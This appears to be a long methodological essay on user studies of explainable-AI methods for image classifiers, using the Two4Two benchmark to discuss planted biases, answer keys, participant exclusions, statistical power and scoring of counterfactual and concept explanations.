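| Bending of the spine | 3.6% | 0.605 | 0.000 |

The legs define the animals, yet their flip rate is only 41.7%, partly because a random new position often falls on the same side as the old one. If new positions are evenly spread, even a perfect classifier would change its answer only about half the time.

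Colour has a much lower limit. An ideal classifier would use colour only for the 7.7% of animals with ambiguous legs, and a random new colour would change its prediction for at most half of those, or 3.8% of all animals. The network's rate is higher, at 7.1%, but some of the excess is probably noise, since changing the background flips 2.6% of predictions even though the background has no link to the class.

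That noise comes from animals near the dividing line. A logit change of about 0.5 doesn't flip the prediction for an animal with a logit of 4, but it can easily flip one with a logit of 0.3. Rendering an animal in a new pose or on a new background changes thousands of pixels, and the network doesn't filter out all of these changes. This is a good reason to measure the unlinked attributes as well. Without them, a researcher might see that shape flips 3.9% of predictions and take this as proof that the network uses shape.

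### The doubtful status of block shape

The published answer key lists legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture (rotation and bending) as irrelevant. Sixt and colleagues fixed this key before they collected any answers, so they could not have fitted it to the results. Legs and colour clearly belong among the relevant attributes, but including shape is harder to justify.

Two of the three measures give it almost no support. Changing the shape flips 3.9% of predictions, and bending the spine, which has no link to the class, flips 3.6%. The published flip rates are all multiples of 0.02%, as they would be if the researchers had compared 5,000 pairs for each attribute. In that case shape flipped 196 predictions and bending 182, a difference that could easily be chance. The median logit change for shape (0.577) is smaller than for five of the seven attributes with no link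 to the class, including bending (0.605) and turning the animal about its vertical axis (0.669). Sixt and colleagues were themselves surprised that unrelated attributes flipped predictions almost as often as shape did.

They based their case for shape on the direction of the effect. Making the blocks rounder usually pushes the logit the same way, whereas bending the spine pushes it up about as often as down. The R² for shape is 0.307 (a correlation of about 0.55), while none of the seven unlinked attributes exceeds 0.007, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance.

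Measurements inside the network are consistent with this. Its last step multiplies internal features by a list of weights and adds up the results to get the logit, so a change in the features at right angles to the weights has no effect on the logit. The average angle between the change and the weights is 79.9° when the legs change, 85.3° for colour, 88.5° for shape and between 89.7° and 90.0° for the unlinked attributes. Shape is closer to the unlinked attributes than to colour, and individual shape changes vary by about 1.5° around their average, so many of them look just like changes to an unlinked attribute.

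Another result appears to give stronger evidence that the classifier uses shape. The network is invertible, so researchers can turn its internal features back into a picture. When Sixt and colleagues moved the features along the weights so that the logit covered almost its full range, block shape changed by 0.624 on its scale from 0 to 1. That is nearly as much as the legs (0.662) and more than colour (0.440).

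However, this doesn't show that shape by itself moves the logit that much. The network was also learning what the images as a whole look like, and in those images round blocks are correlated with outstretched legs. The round blocks may therefore appear in the reconstructed pictures only because the legs do. Changing one attribute at a time is the better test because the others stay fixed, and it showed that colour mattered more than shape.

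R² has two weaknesses as a test of relevance. It measures how consistent an effect is but not how large, so an attribute that always moved the logit by a negligible 0.01 in the expected direction would score close to 1. It also measures only how well a straight line fits. If bending the spine in either direction made a network more likely to predict Peeky, the effects of left and right bends would cancel out and R² would be near 0, even though the network was using the bend. An R² of 0.000 for bending therefore doesn't quite prove that bending is irrelevant.

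Another problem is that a test image of an obvious Peeky with round blocks shows an animal that was rare in training, and a network may respond oddly to unfamiliar combinations.

The network's output probably depends on shape, but weakly. Whether that makes shape "relevant" depends on what the word means. Participants had to say how relevant each attribute was "for the system", and could answer only "relevant" or "irrelevant". Someone who answers "irrelevant" because shape hardly ever changes the prediction has understood the network rather well, but that answer is wrong according to the key. Reclassifying shape as irrelevant would change the participants' scores.

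A new study could avoid the problem by stating in advance what counts as relevant. For example, an attribute might have to exceed every unlinked attribute on all three measures by more than chance would explain. Colour meets this rule, but shape does not. The researcher could then strengthen the shape bias and train again, or leave shape out of the questionnaire. Training the same network on images without a planted bias would also help. If shape had an R² near 0 in that network, the planted link would be the likely cause of the 0.307.

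### A score for artefacts added to photographs

With a stamped artefact, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, the experimenter can use a simpler check, because there are only two versions of each image. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* defines a spurious score for this purpose. Let j be the class that carried the artefact in training. The score is

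spurious score = P(prediction with the artefact is j | prediction without the artefact is not j)

In one of the study's tasks, a network sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, and the tag appeared on the images of children before puberty. To compute the score, the experimenter takes clean X-rays that the network assigns to the other four stages, adds the tag, and measures the fraction that the network now assigns to the pre-puberty stage. If 180 out of 200 switch, the score is 0.90.

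The researchers used the tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background as artefacts. They counted a network as "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for one of these, and as "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for all three artefacts and every class. Networks between the two cut-offs belonged to neither group.

The normal networks, trained without the artefact, serve as a control. Blurring the background also removes information, which might by itself change some predictions. If the normal networks hardly ever switch to class j when we blur the background, we can rule out loss of information as the cause of those switches.

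The score is a stricter kind of flip rate that counts only switches to a particular class, and only in images where such a switch is possible. The two cut-offs give a clear contrast between networks whose predictions an artefact can almost always override and networks that it hardly affects.

This suits a tag, but it would not suit a bias like colour in Two4Two, which the network uses mainly for borderline images. Randomly changing the colour flips 7.1% of that network's predictions. Even if the experimenter always chose the most misleading colour, the score would probably stay far below 0.85, and the network would not qualify as relying on colour. The cut-offs of 0.85 and 0.1 are also arbitrary, and a researcher who wants to study weaker biases would have to choose others or report the score itself.

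### Choosing how strong to make the bias

An experimenter can strengthen a bias by making the cue match the class more often. Dembinsky and colleagues used match rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, and at each rate they checked the classifier's reliance on the cue in two ways.

First they compared accuracy on new images with the same match rate to accuracy on images with randomly assigned cues. As the match rate in training rose, accuracy went up on the matching images and down on the random ones, which is what we would expect from a network that uses the cue. Then they showed the network images that contained only the garment or only the cue, and took the difference:

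foreground preference = accuracy on garment-only images − accuracy on cue-only images

A negative value means that the cue alone is a better guide to the network's answer than the garment alone.

A ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied mostly on the coloured square at all three match rates. With backgrounds and tints, it relied mostly on the garment at 50%, on the garment and the cue about equally at 80%, and more on the cue at 95%. The match rates were the same for all three cues, so the difference must come from how easily the network learns each one. So a researcher can't simply copy a match rate from one kind of bias to another.

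Park and colleagues tested match rates up to 100%. In one experiment, they took ten methods of turning an image into numbers, mostly existing networks, and trained a simple classifier on top of each to recognise textured digits. The table shows the averages. In conflict images, the texture belongs to a different digit.

| Match rate in training | Information in the texture | Correct on matching images | Correct on conflict images | Chose by texture on conflict images |
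|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0 bits | 61.7% | 58.9% | 5.1% |
| 25% | 0.13 bits | 76.6% | 56.8% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 0.74 bits | 86.1% | 50.5% | 17.4% |
| 75% | 1.72 bits | 91.2% | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| 100% | 3.32 bits | 98.7% | 0.5% | 97.5% |

The second column follows from a formula that Park and colleagues give for the information that the texture carries about the class. With K classes and match rate p, it is

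I = log₂ K + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1))

Information does not rise evenly with the match rate. Going from 75% to 100% almost doubles the information, and accuracy on conflict images falls from 38.3% to 0.5%. Accuracy also falls because, at 100%, the texture matches the digit in every training image, so nothing in training pushes the classifier to learn the digits.

These classifiers still recognised many digits at a match rate of 75%. That rate was too high when Park and colleagues trained whole networks on textured photographs. Those networks classified 74.7% of conflict images by texture and only 8.8% by object. The right match rate depends on both the training method and the cue, so it is best to try several.

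Besides adjusting the match rate, an experimenter can strengthen a bias without making it more predictive. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varies the size of a patch added to handwritten digits and finds that a larger patch makes the shortcut more available to the network. However, a larger patch is also easier for participants to see. A researcher can also build the reliance into the classifier by hand instead of depending on training to produce it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) does this for 130 models, with adjustable strength.

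### Signs that the planting has failed

The simplest failure is that the classifier doesn't learn the planted bias. The biased attribute's flip rate, median logit change and R² then look like those of the unlinked attributes. Accuracy won't show this, since a classifier that ignores colour in Two4Two can still reach about 96%. The experimenter can widen the overlap, strengthen the link or make the attribute more prominent, then retrain and measure again. If the classifier still doesn't learn the bias, the attribute can stay in the questionnaire as an irrelevant one, which may be a good test of whether participants are judging the classifier or just the pictures.

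The opposite failure is a bias so strong that the classifier relies on it too much. The classifier then does very well on images that contain the bias and badly on images where the bias points to the wrong class. In Two4Two, the measurements for the legs would shrink towards those of the background, and the answer key might then list the legs as irrelevant, even though participants have just learned that the legs define the animals. The experimenter should weaken the bias and, in any case, leave some training images in which it is misleading.

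Networks trained on the same images can also differ in how much they rely on the planted bias, depending on chance and on when the researcher stops training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) examined a network that learned to sort coloured handwritten digits into two classes. The network learned to use the colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later in training. Randomness in the data and in the training procedure affected the balance between the two.

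Further training can also undo an earlier result. Park and colleagues trained one group of networks on photographs with random textures, and these networks chose by texture in only 6.8% of conflict images. After one pass through images in which the texture was a strong clue, the figure rose to 82.7%, and after 48 passes it was 100%.

Training several networks from different random starts shows how much their reliance varies. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* used five per condition, and Dembinsky and colleagues used ten for their standard networks. For a study with people, the experimenter can then pick a network in which every attribute is clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant. This is acceptable as long as the experimenter picks the network before any participant has answered.

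The key then applies only to that network in its final state. Sixt and colleagues released their trained network with the images, so others can repeat the study with the same key. Anyone who trains a new network on those images has to measure what that network relies on.

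## Designing the study that participants take

Once the answer key is fixed, the experimenter has to decide what to ask participants. Some common questions work badly because people can answer them well without learning anything about the classifier, or badly even after finding the bias.

### Choosing the question

Sixt and colleagues asked about reliance directly by having participants mark each of five attributes as "relevant" or "irrelevant". The answer key lists background and posture as irrelevant, so someone who marks everything relevant gets only three right.

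This task has weaknesses too. Guessing gets half the answers right on average. The questionnaire names every candidate, so people who never noticed the shape of the blocks learn from the question that it might matter. Schüßler's dissertation, *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision*, which includes the Two4Two work, also points out that marking attributes does not test whether people understand how the attributes combine. Colour helps the Two4Two classifier mainly when the legs are ambiguous, but a participant can correctly answer "relevant" without knowing that.

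A second option is to ask whether people would recommend the classifier for use, on the assumption that they wouldn't if they knew it was biased. But some participants in the Two4Two pilots called a classifier they knew to be biased "good enough", which is defensible if it is nearly always right. A favourable answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the participant missed the bias.

Other studies let people pick the unwanted feature from a list. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants saw the concepts that a classifier relied on and marked those that seemed irrelevant to the task. The researchers had added some potentially spurious concepts to the list, and the instructions gave the example of a wolf classifier that relies on snow. This is a sensible way to repair a classifier, but it doesn't test whether people can discover what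 the classifier relies on, because the list already shows them. Participants only need common sense to mark the irrelevant concepts.

*DEXTER* (2025), whose software generates reports about a classifier's biases, used ratings instead. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 100 workers rated from 1 to 5 how well each report reflected the presence or absence of a gender bias. Such ratings can show that a report is clear about a bias, but not that a reader who had to find the bias alone would have succeeded.

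Asking people how satisfied they are with an explanation is even worse. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations raise satisfaction whether or not they are correct. But Suh and colleagues found many papers whose only test was a question like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?"

Free description avoids giving hints, because participants have to name the features themselves. The husky study used this method, counting how many students mentioned snow or the background. But someone has to interpret each answer, and talkative people name more features, some of them right by luck. When a participant leaves out an attribute, they may have ruled it out or never considered it, so correct rejections are almost impossible to count, although false alarms are easy to count.

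Alqaraawi and colleagues tried to solve this by also asking which features the classifier ignored, but many participants misread the question and those answers had to be dropped from the analysis. Asking participants to mark each attribute as "relevant" or "irrelevant" gets the same information with less confusion. Sixt and colleagues did this and also asked for a short written reason, which keeps some of the benefits of free description.

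### What forward prediction measures

For their main task, forward prediction, Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples, of which six were correct detections, three were animals the network had missed, and three were false detections. Four groups of 16 saw these examples with heat maps, with the network's numerical scores, with both, or with neither. Nobody saw a heat map for the photograph they were asked about, since it could have given away the answer.

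People who saw heat maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't (p = 0.045). Guessing would give 50%. The numerical scores made no significant difference, and neither heat maps nor scores made people more confident.

These percentages depend heavily on which photographs the researchers chose. The network was right about only six of the 14, or 43%, but participants expected it to be right 67% of the time. They seem to have partly answered what was in the picture instead of what the network would say, so they scored 79.4% on the photographs the network got right, 46.9% on its false detections and 36.7% on the animals it missed. If the network had been right about 12 of the 14 photographs and made one error of each type, the same success rates would have produced an overall score of 74%, without anyone understanding the network any better.

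The paper's conclusion gives different figures for the errors, 49.2% for false detections and 43.8% for missed animals. They probably refer only to the people who saw heat maps, because on that reading all the published percentages fit together. We can then work out the results for both groups:

| What the network did | Photographs | Correct predictions with heat maps | Correct predictions without heat maps |
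|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the animal | 6 | 80% | 79% |
| Detected an animal that wasn't there | 4 | 49% | 45% |
| Missed the animal | 4 | 44% | 30% |

If this reconstruction is right, the group with heat maps gave 25 more correct answers, 18 of them on the four photographs in which the network missed the animal. The heat maps may have made people a little more willing to expect a miss. But with only four such photographs, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the gain, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support firm conclusions about separate types of result.

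Forward prediction is the most demanding of these tasks, since people must know which attributes matter, how much, and how they combine. It suits testing whether people can anticipate a classifier, but is less useful for finding out whether they have noticed a particular bias. In Two4Two, for example, someone who knew only about the legs could predict nearly all of the classifier's outputs.

People who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants used a model to estimate apartment prices. Participants who saw a simple formula with two inputs were better at predicting the model's output. But in the first two experiments, people who could see the formula were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes on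 unusual apartments, such as one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. This disadvantage disappeared when participants made their own estimate first, or when a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual. The researchers suspect that the extra detail distracted people. The experiments used prices rather than images, but the result is a good reason not to substitute forward prediction for questions about biases.

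### The prediction grid as a control

A study of whether an explanation helps needs a comparison group that sees something useful but not the explanation. Shymanski and colleagues object to comparisons with no explanation, because they expect almost anything to do better than nothing on most measures. Suh and colleagues describe papers that chose an obviously bad alternative, such as an explanation with grammatical errors. Anyone with access to a classifier can run it on some pictures and look at the results, so a new method should have to do better than that.

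The prediction grid is an organised version of this. It shows 50 pictures that the network had not trained on, arranged in ten rows and five columns, and each column covers a fifth of the logit values. The earlier grid by Schuessler and colleagues (2021) had 150 pictures, but pilot studies showed that people's attention was limited.

Every condition in the 2022 study contained 50 pictures, so no group had more to look at. In the counterfactual condition, each row showed five versions of one animal, ranging from one classified with high certainty as Peeky to one classified with high certainty as Stretchy. In the concept condition, each row showed five pictures with highlighted regions.

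Grids with the same number of pictures can still give people different amounts of information. The prediction grid shows 50 different animals, while the counterfactual grid shows ten animals in five versions each. The concept grid doesn't sort pictures by the classifier's score. If people do worse with the concept grid than with the prediction grid, the highlighted regions may be confusing them, or they may need the pictures sorted by score. A fourth group that saw the prediction grid with highlighted regions could separate these explanations.

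Each participant should see only one condition, because what people learn from one explanation would help them with the next. The control group also has to take part at the same time as the others. Participants who saw the prediction grid averaged 73.4% in a validation study and 80.8% in the main study. The difference may well be chance, but reusing the earlier scores as the control would have made every explanation look about seven points better.

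### Preparing participants

Sixt and colleagues showed participants three narrated videos, each under four minutes long. The videos introduced the two animals, machine learning and biases, and the type of explanation the participant would use. A written summary and multiple-choice questions followed each video. People who failed a test could go through the material again, but were excluded if they failed a second time.

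The tutorial has to show what a bias looks like without revealing the biases being tested. If the example showed a classifier that relies on colour, participants would look for colour, and their answers would reflect the tutorial as much as the explanation. Sixt and colleagues therefore made mock explanations with different biases from those in the study. Participants knew there might be biases, but not which ones.

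These mock explanations were idealised, which makes the principle easy to grasp. But participants who have learned from a perfect example may conclude that an attribute is irrelevant when the real explanation shows it only faintly or only in some rows. A tutorial could include one messy example to prevent this.

Participants needed fluent English, an academic degree and an approval rate of at least 90% on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies. They earned an average of £11.45 an hour, including a bonus of £0.40 for each correct answer. With five questions, the bonus was worth up to £2, but guessing would earn £1 on average. Working out the answers therefore added only about £1, a modest reward for a task that many participants found difficult. The bonus also depended on the answer key, so people who sensibly judged the weak effect of block shape to be irrelevant lost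 £0.40.

### Written reasons in the age of chatbots

Participants had to justify each answer in a full sentence. These justifications help researchers understand mistakes and screen out unsuitable participants. Two annotators read them to find people who had pasted the same short answer for every attribute or had seriously misunderstood the task.

Sixt and colleagues collected their answers before ChatGPT existed. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) measured how common chatbot answers have become in online surveys. They recorded copying, pasting and typing in a survey about drones, and asked people whether they had used AI. In data from summer 2025, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Answers from flagged participants had a median of 31 words, compared with 12 for the others. A filter for short, careless answers would miss most of the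 flagged answers and might remove some honest people who don't write much.

Other old safeguards had mixed results. The flagged participants took, if anything, longer over the survey, so a minimum time would not have caught them. But only 67.4% of them passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others, perhaps because they clicked through it carelessly. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of the answers were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Asking people on Prolific not to use AI looked more promising. None of 50 participants were flagged, compared with four in 50, although the difference could be chance.

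Software can also complete a whole survey by itself. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It transcribes a video's audio, describes one frame from every three seconds of footage, and types answers one key at a time with plausible typos, so neither a video tutorial nor a keystroke record would reliably stop it. Such a program would be particularly damaging in a study of explanations, because it might look at the grid and score well without any person having understood the explanation.

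How often this happens is less clear. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, and around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool, and Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check it. Prolific tested the tool on surveys completed entirely by software, so the low figure may not include people who paste in a few chatbot answers.

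A new study should avoid Mechanical Turk. It should ask participants not to use AI, record whether they paste text, and ask at the end whether they used AI, with a promise that the answer won't affect their pay. The researcher should decide in advance which of these signs of AI use will lead to exclusion.

### Preregistration and exclusions

Preregistering a study means publishing its hypotheses, statistical tests and exclusion rules before collecting data. This prevents researchers from trying many analyses and reporting only the one that worked. Sixt and colleagues preregistered both of their studies, including the answer key. For the main study, they predicted that people would do better with counterfactuals than with the prediction grid, and worse with concepts.

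A public plan also lets readers see what changed. For the validation study, Sixt and colleagues planned one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, but reported two-sided tests. This change is harmless because two-sided tests are stricter. The plan also fixed the number of participants without explaining it, and the form they used did not require a justification.

The survey automatically excluded anyone who skipped a video, failed a comprehension test twice, took more than 77 minutes, or answered the questions about attributes in under 30 seconds. These rules removed 145 people from the main study, and replacements were admitted until 240 had finished. The two annotators then removed 48 of those 240 (20%) based on their written answers. This left 192 of the 385 people, about half.

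This kind of filtering helps because people who aren't paying attention add noise, which can hide a real difference between explanations. But the scores then come only from people with degrees who watched three videos, passed the tests and wrote sensible answers, so a typical user would probably do worse.

The later removals cause a more serious problem, as they were uneven:

| Condition | Completed | Removed afterwards | Kept |
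|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction grid | 80 | 9 (11%) | 71 |
| Counterfactuals | 80 | 18 (23%) | 62 |
| Concepts | 80 | 21 (26%) | 59 |

If all conditions had the same underlying removal rate, differences this large would occur about 5% of the time, so the explanations quite likely affected who was removed. A confusing explanation can lead a careful person to write a confused answer, which an annotator may mistake for a failure to understand the instructions. Removing that person makes the explanation look better than it is. Groups that were comparable after random assignment are no longer comparable if the conditions then lose different kinds of people.

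Removing participants could have affected the comparison. Among the people kept, the average score was 84.5% with counterfactuals and 80.8% with the prediction grid. If everyone removed from these two groups had scored 50%, as if by guessing, including them would lower the averages to roughly 76.7% and 77.3%, eliminating the small lead for counterfactuals. We don't know how the removed participants actually scored, but a new study could publish its results with and without the people it excludes.

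The early exclusions could have a similar effect. The third video described the type of explanation used in the participant's condition, so more people would fail the test on that video, and be excluded, if the method was hard to understand. The experimenter can reduce the problem by assigning people to conditions only after the general tests and then counting the failures in each condition.

The later removals also depended heavily on judgment. The annotators' agreement was 0.643 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. Written answers that mention highlighted regions also reveal which condition the participant was in, so annotators can't easily judge them blind. A mechanical rule avoids such judgments. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023), for example, removed 19 people for failing more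 than one attention or memory check.

### Piloting for difficulty

Before comparing explanations, the experimenter should give a small group the prediction grid alone, to check whether people understand the task and whether the planted biases are neither obvious nor impossible to find. Two4Two reports two such validation studies, which used different images and different ways of asking. The table shows the share of participants who judged each attribute correctly.

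| Attribute | 2021 study (30 people) | 2022 study (43 people kept of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 83% | 86% |
| Animal colour | 43% | 49% |
| Rotation | 47% | No planted bias |
| Block shape | No planted bias | 74% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 83% | 86% |

Asking about the legs is a useful check on the tutorial. Participants have just learned that the legs define the animals, so most should expect the classifier to use them. If many call the legs irrelevant, the instructions or the question may be unclear. In both studies, more than 80% correctly called them relevant.

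The two figures for colour are similar but can't be compared directly, because the participants answered in different ways. In 2021, they rated on a seven-point scale how plausible it was that the classifier used colour. In 2022, they chose between "relevant" and "irrelevant", so participants who guessed would be right about half the time. We would therefore expect a score close to the observed 49% if nobody had discovered the colour bias.

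To correct for guessing, suppose that a fraction k of participants know the answer and everyone else guesses. The expected share of correct answers is

share correct = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × (share correct) − 1

This gives 72% for the legs, 49% for block shape and roughly 0% for colour. The formula is only a guide, because people who get an answer wrong may not have guessed. Someone may look carefully at the grid, see both red and blue Stretchies, and conclude that colour can't matter. If so, some people did find the bias and others confidently rejected it. The written reasons can help tell these cases apart.

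With 43 people, chance alone could also move the figure for colour by about 15 percentage points in either direction. Sixt and colleagues' conclusion needs less precision. They compared each person's answers for legs and colour, and found that colour was clearly harder (p < 0.0001). Block shape was not significantly harder than legs (p = 0.30). At least one bias was difficult with the grid alone, so a better explanation could still improve people's answers.

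After weakening a bias that was too easy to find, the experimenter has to retrain the network and measure its reliance on the biased attribute again. If hardly anyone finds a bias, it is worth testing one promising explanation on a few people before making the bias stronger. Pilot participants must not take part in the main study, since they have already thought about the attributes.

### How many people, and at what cost

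The number of participants should depend on the smallest difference that the experimenter wants to detect. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / difference)²

where n is the number of people in each group and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The value 1.96 belongs to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

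This example assumes a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is not a published figure but is reasonable for a score based on five yes-or-no questions, each worth 20 points. Detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 63 people per group, and detecting a difference of 4 points takes about 393. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed. If the study later removes 20% of participants, as the main Two4Two study did, it needs 79 and 492 completed responses per group instead.

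Under the same assumption, the main study could reliably detect differences of about 10 points between counterfactuals and the prediction grid. The observed difference was 3.7 points. If that were the true difference, the study would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting it, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean that the two methods are equally good.

The forward-prediction study by Alqaraawi and colleagues also had too few participants for the size of the effect it found. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the average scores of people with and without heat maps differed by 5.6 points. If this is the true difference, a repeat with 32 people in each group would reach significance only about half the time.

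Many studies are far smaller. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 21 purely quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants. A study with eight people in each of two groups and the same assumed spread could reliably detect only differences of 28 points or more. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) summarises a survey of 220 user studies, which found that most did not justify their sample size. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* is an exception. Its researchers calculated beforehand that they needed 207 participants for 90% power to detect a medium-sized effect.

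Asking more questions can be cheaper than recruiting more people. If each participant judged two networks with different biases, the score would be based on ten answers per person instead of five. If those answers were fully independent, half as many people would be enough. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because some people are better at the task than others and everyone learns from judging the first network.

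Sixt and colleagues spent around £5,000, including pilot studies and software licences. They estimated that repeating both studies would cost about £2,500 without the licences, and that a study comparing one new explanation with the prediction grid would cost about £1,400. If the last estimate is for 80 completed responses per group, it comes to £8.75 per response. At that price, a study large enough to detect a difference of 4 points would cost about £8,600, plus the researchers' time.

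## Scoring the answers, worked through on the main published study

In their main study, Sixt and colleagues scored each participant by the percentage of the five attributes they classified correctly. The 192 people in the analysis averaged 80.8% with the prediction grid, 84.5% with counterfactuals and 32.2% with concept explanations. To interpret these averages, we need to know what each explanation showed people and what mistakes they made.

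### Making the counterfactuals

The counterfactuals started as a separate project. Schüßler recounts that the team first tested them on celebrity portraits, where participants' knowledge of human faces influenced their reasoning, and that the resulting paper did not pass peer review. The team then combined the method with Two4Two for a stricter test.

Many methods use a separate image generator to draw the altered pictures, and the generator may introduce changes of its own. Sixt and colleagues avoided this by making the classifier itself invertible, which means that every layer can run backwards. The network φ turns a picture x into a list of features z, and a simple formula turns the features into the logit:

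z = φ(x)

f(x) = w·z + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each feature, w·z is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights, and b is a constant. Because the network is invertible, φ⁻¹(z) gives back the original picture. A counterfactual takes four steps:

1. Run the picture forwards to get its features z and its logit f(x).
2. Choose a target logit t, and compute the step size α = (t − f(x)) / (w·w).
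3. Add α times the weights to the features, which gives z + αw.
4. Run the network backwards to get the altered picture, φ⁻¹(z + αw).

The new logit is w·(z + αw) + b, which equals f(x) + α(w·w), so it matches the target exactly. Suppose a Peeky has a logit of −3, we want a Stretchy with a logit of 3, and w·w is 4. Then α is 6/4 = 1.5.

Moving along w reaches a given logit with the smallest change in the features, because any movement perpendicular to w changes the features without changing the logit. However, the smallest change in the features may not produce the smallest change in the picture. The altered picture can also differ in ways that hardly affect the classifier's output, and this confused some participants.

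The network learned to tell the animals apart and, at the same time, to model what the pictures look like in general. The second task keeps the altered pictures realistic, but it also makes the network large. The network has 261 million parameters and 687 layers, and the classifier uses the first 641 of those layers. The counterfactuals in a row were made from the original picture, which did not appear in the row.

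### Making the concept explanations

For the concept explanations, Sixt and colleagues adapted an existing method to the same network. They used the activity at layer 342, about halfway to the classifier, where the network represents each picture as an 8-by-8 grid. Each cell holds a long list of numbers describing the network's response there.

Matrix factorisation then looks for a few patterns that can approximately reproduce all these lists. If A is a table with one row per cell, the method finds two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

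A ≈ S × V

V contains ten patterns, and S records how strongly each cell shows each pattern. The researchers kept the five patterns that correlated most with the logit. For each pattern, they showed one row of five example pictures for positive contributions and another for negative contributions, and highlighted the matching regions.

The correlations were weak, between 0.21 and 0.34. Squaring them shows that each pattern accounts for only 4% to 12% of the variation in the logit, so the pictures in a row may mostly have shared something the classifier hardly uses. Sixt and colleagues considered labelling the rows "more Peeky" and "more Stretchy" but decided against it because a "more Peeky" row would have included some Stretchies.

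The highlighting was also coarse. Each cell covers a sixty-fourth of the picture, so a highlight on the animal easily includes some background and cannot separate a leg from the end of the spine.

### Accuracy by attribute

The table shows the percentage of people who classified each attribute correctly.

| Attribute | Answer key | Prediction grid (71 people) | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Concepts (59 people) |
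|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | Relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background colour | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The paper's text gives 31.7% for concepts instead of 32.2%. The percentages for the five attributes correspond to 95 correct answers, which is 32.2% of the answers from 59 people or 31.7% of those from 60, so the lower figure may be left over from an earlier count. The difference doesn't affect any conclusion.

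People had similar average scores with counterfactuals and with the grid, but did well on different attributes. With counterfactuals, they scored 23 percentage points higher on colour and 14 higher on legs than with the grid, but 17 lower on the background. Scores for shape and posture hardly differed. Averaged over the five questions, scores were 3.7 points higher with counterfactuals.

Colour matters most here because the researchers built the test around this bias and made it hard to see. Using the earlier correction for guessing, we estimate that 18% of people recognised it with the grid and 65% with counterfactuals.

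Posture is the exception. About 30% of people wrongly called it relevant with either the grid or the counterfactuals, and 28% did so in the validation study. The question covers both bending and rotation, so people may answer "relevant" if they see a chance pattern in either one.

### Which differences are statistically reliable

Each participant answered five questions, so a score could only be a whole number from 0 to 5. Such scores rarely follow a bell curve, and these did not (Shapiro-Wilk test, p < 0.001). Sixt and colleagues therefore used rank-based tests, as they had preregistered for this case.

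A Kruskal-Wallis test ranks all the scores together and checks whether the ranks differ between the three groups by more than chance would explain. They did (p < 0.001). The researchers then used Wilcoxon rank-sum tests, which do the same for two groups, to make the two comparisons they had planned:

- Concepts were worse than the grid (p < 0.001). The effect size r was 0.778, which is very large on a scale from 0 to 1.
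- Counterfactuals did not differ significantly from the grid (p = 0.441, r = 0.091).

Each additional test is another chance to find a difference that isn't real. The Bonferroni correction compensates by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. The preregistration for the main study did not mention a correction, so the researchers added one later. Because the correction makes a positive result harder to get, adding it late raises no suspicion.

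Counterfactuals would have failed to beat the grid even without the correction. If r is the usual statistic, a z-score divided by the square root of the number of people, then z is 0.091 × √133, or about 1.05, which gives an uncorrected two-sided p-value of about 0.29.

Sixt and colleagues state in a footnote that they did not preregister the comparisons for single attributes. These comparisons help explain what happened, but they are weaker evidence than the planned tests because the researchers could choose them after seeing the data. Counterfactuals were significantly better for legs (p < 0.001) and colour (p = 0.033), significantly worse for the background (p = 0.033), and not significantly different for shape or posture (p = 1 for both).

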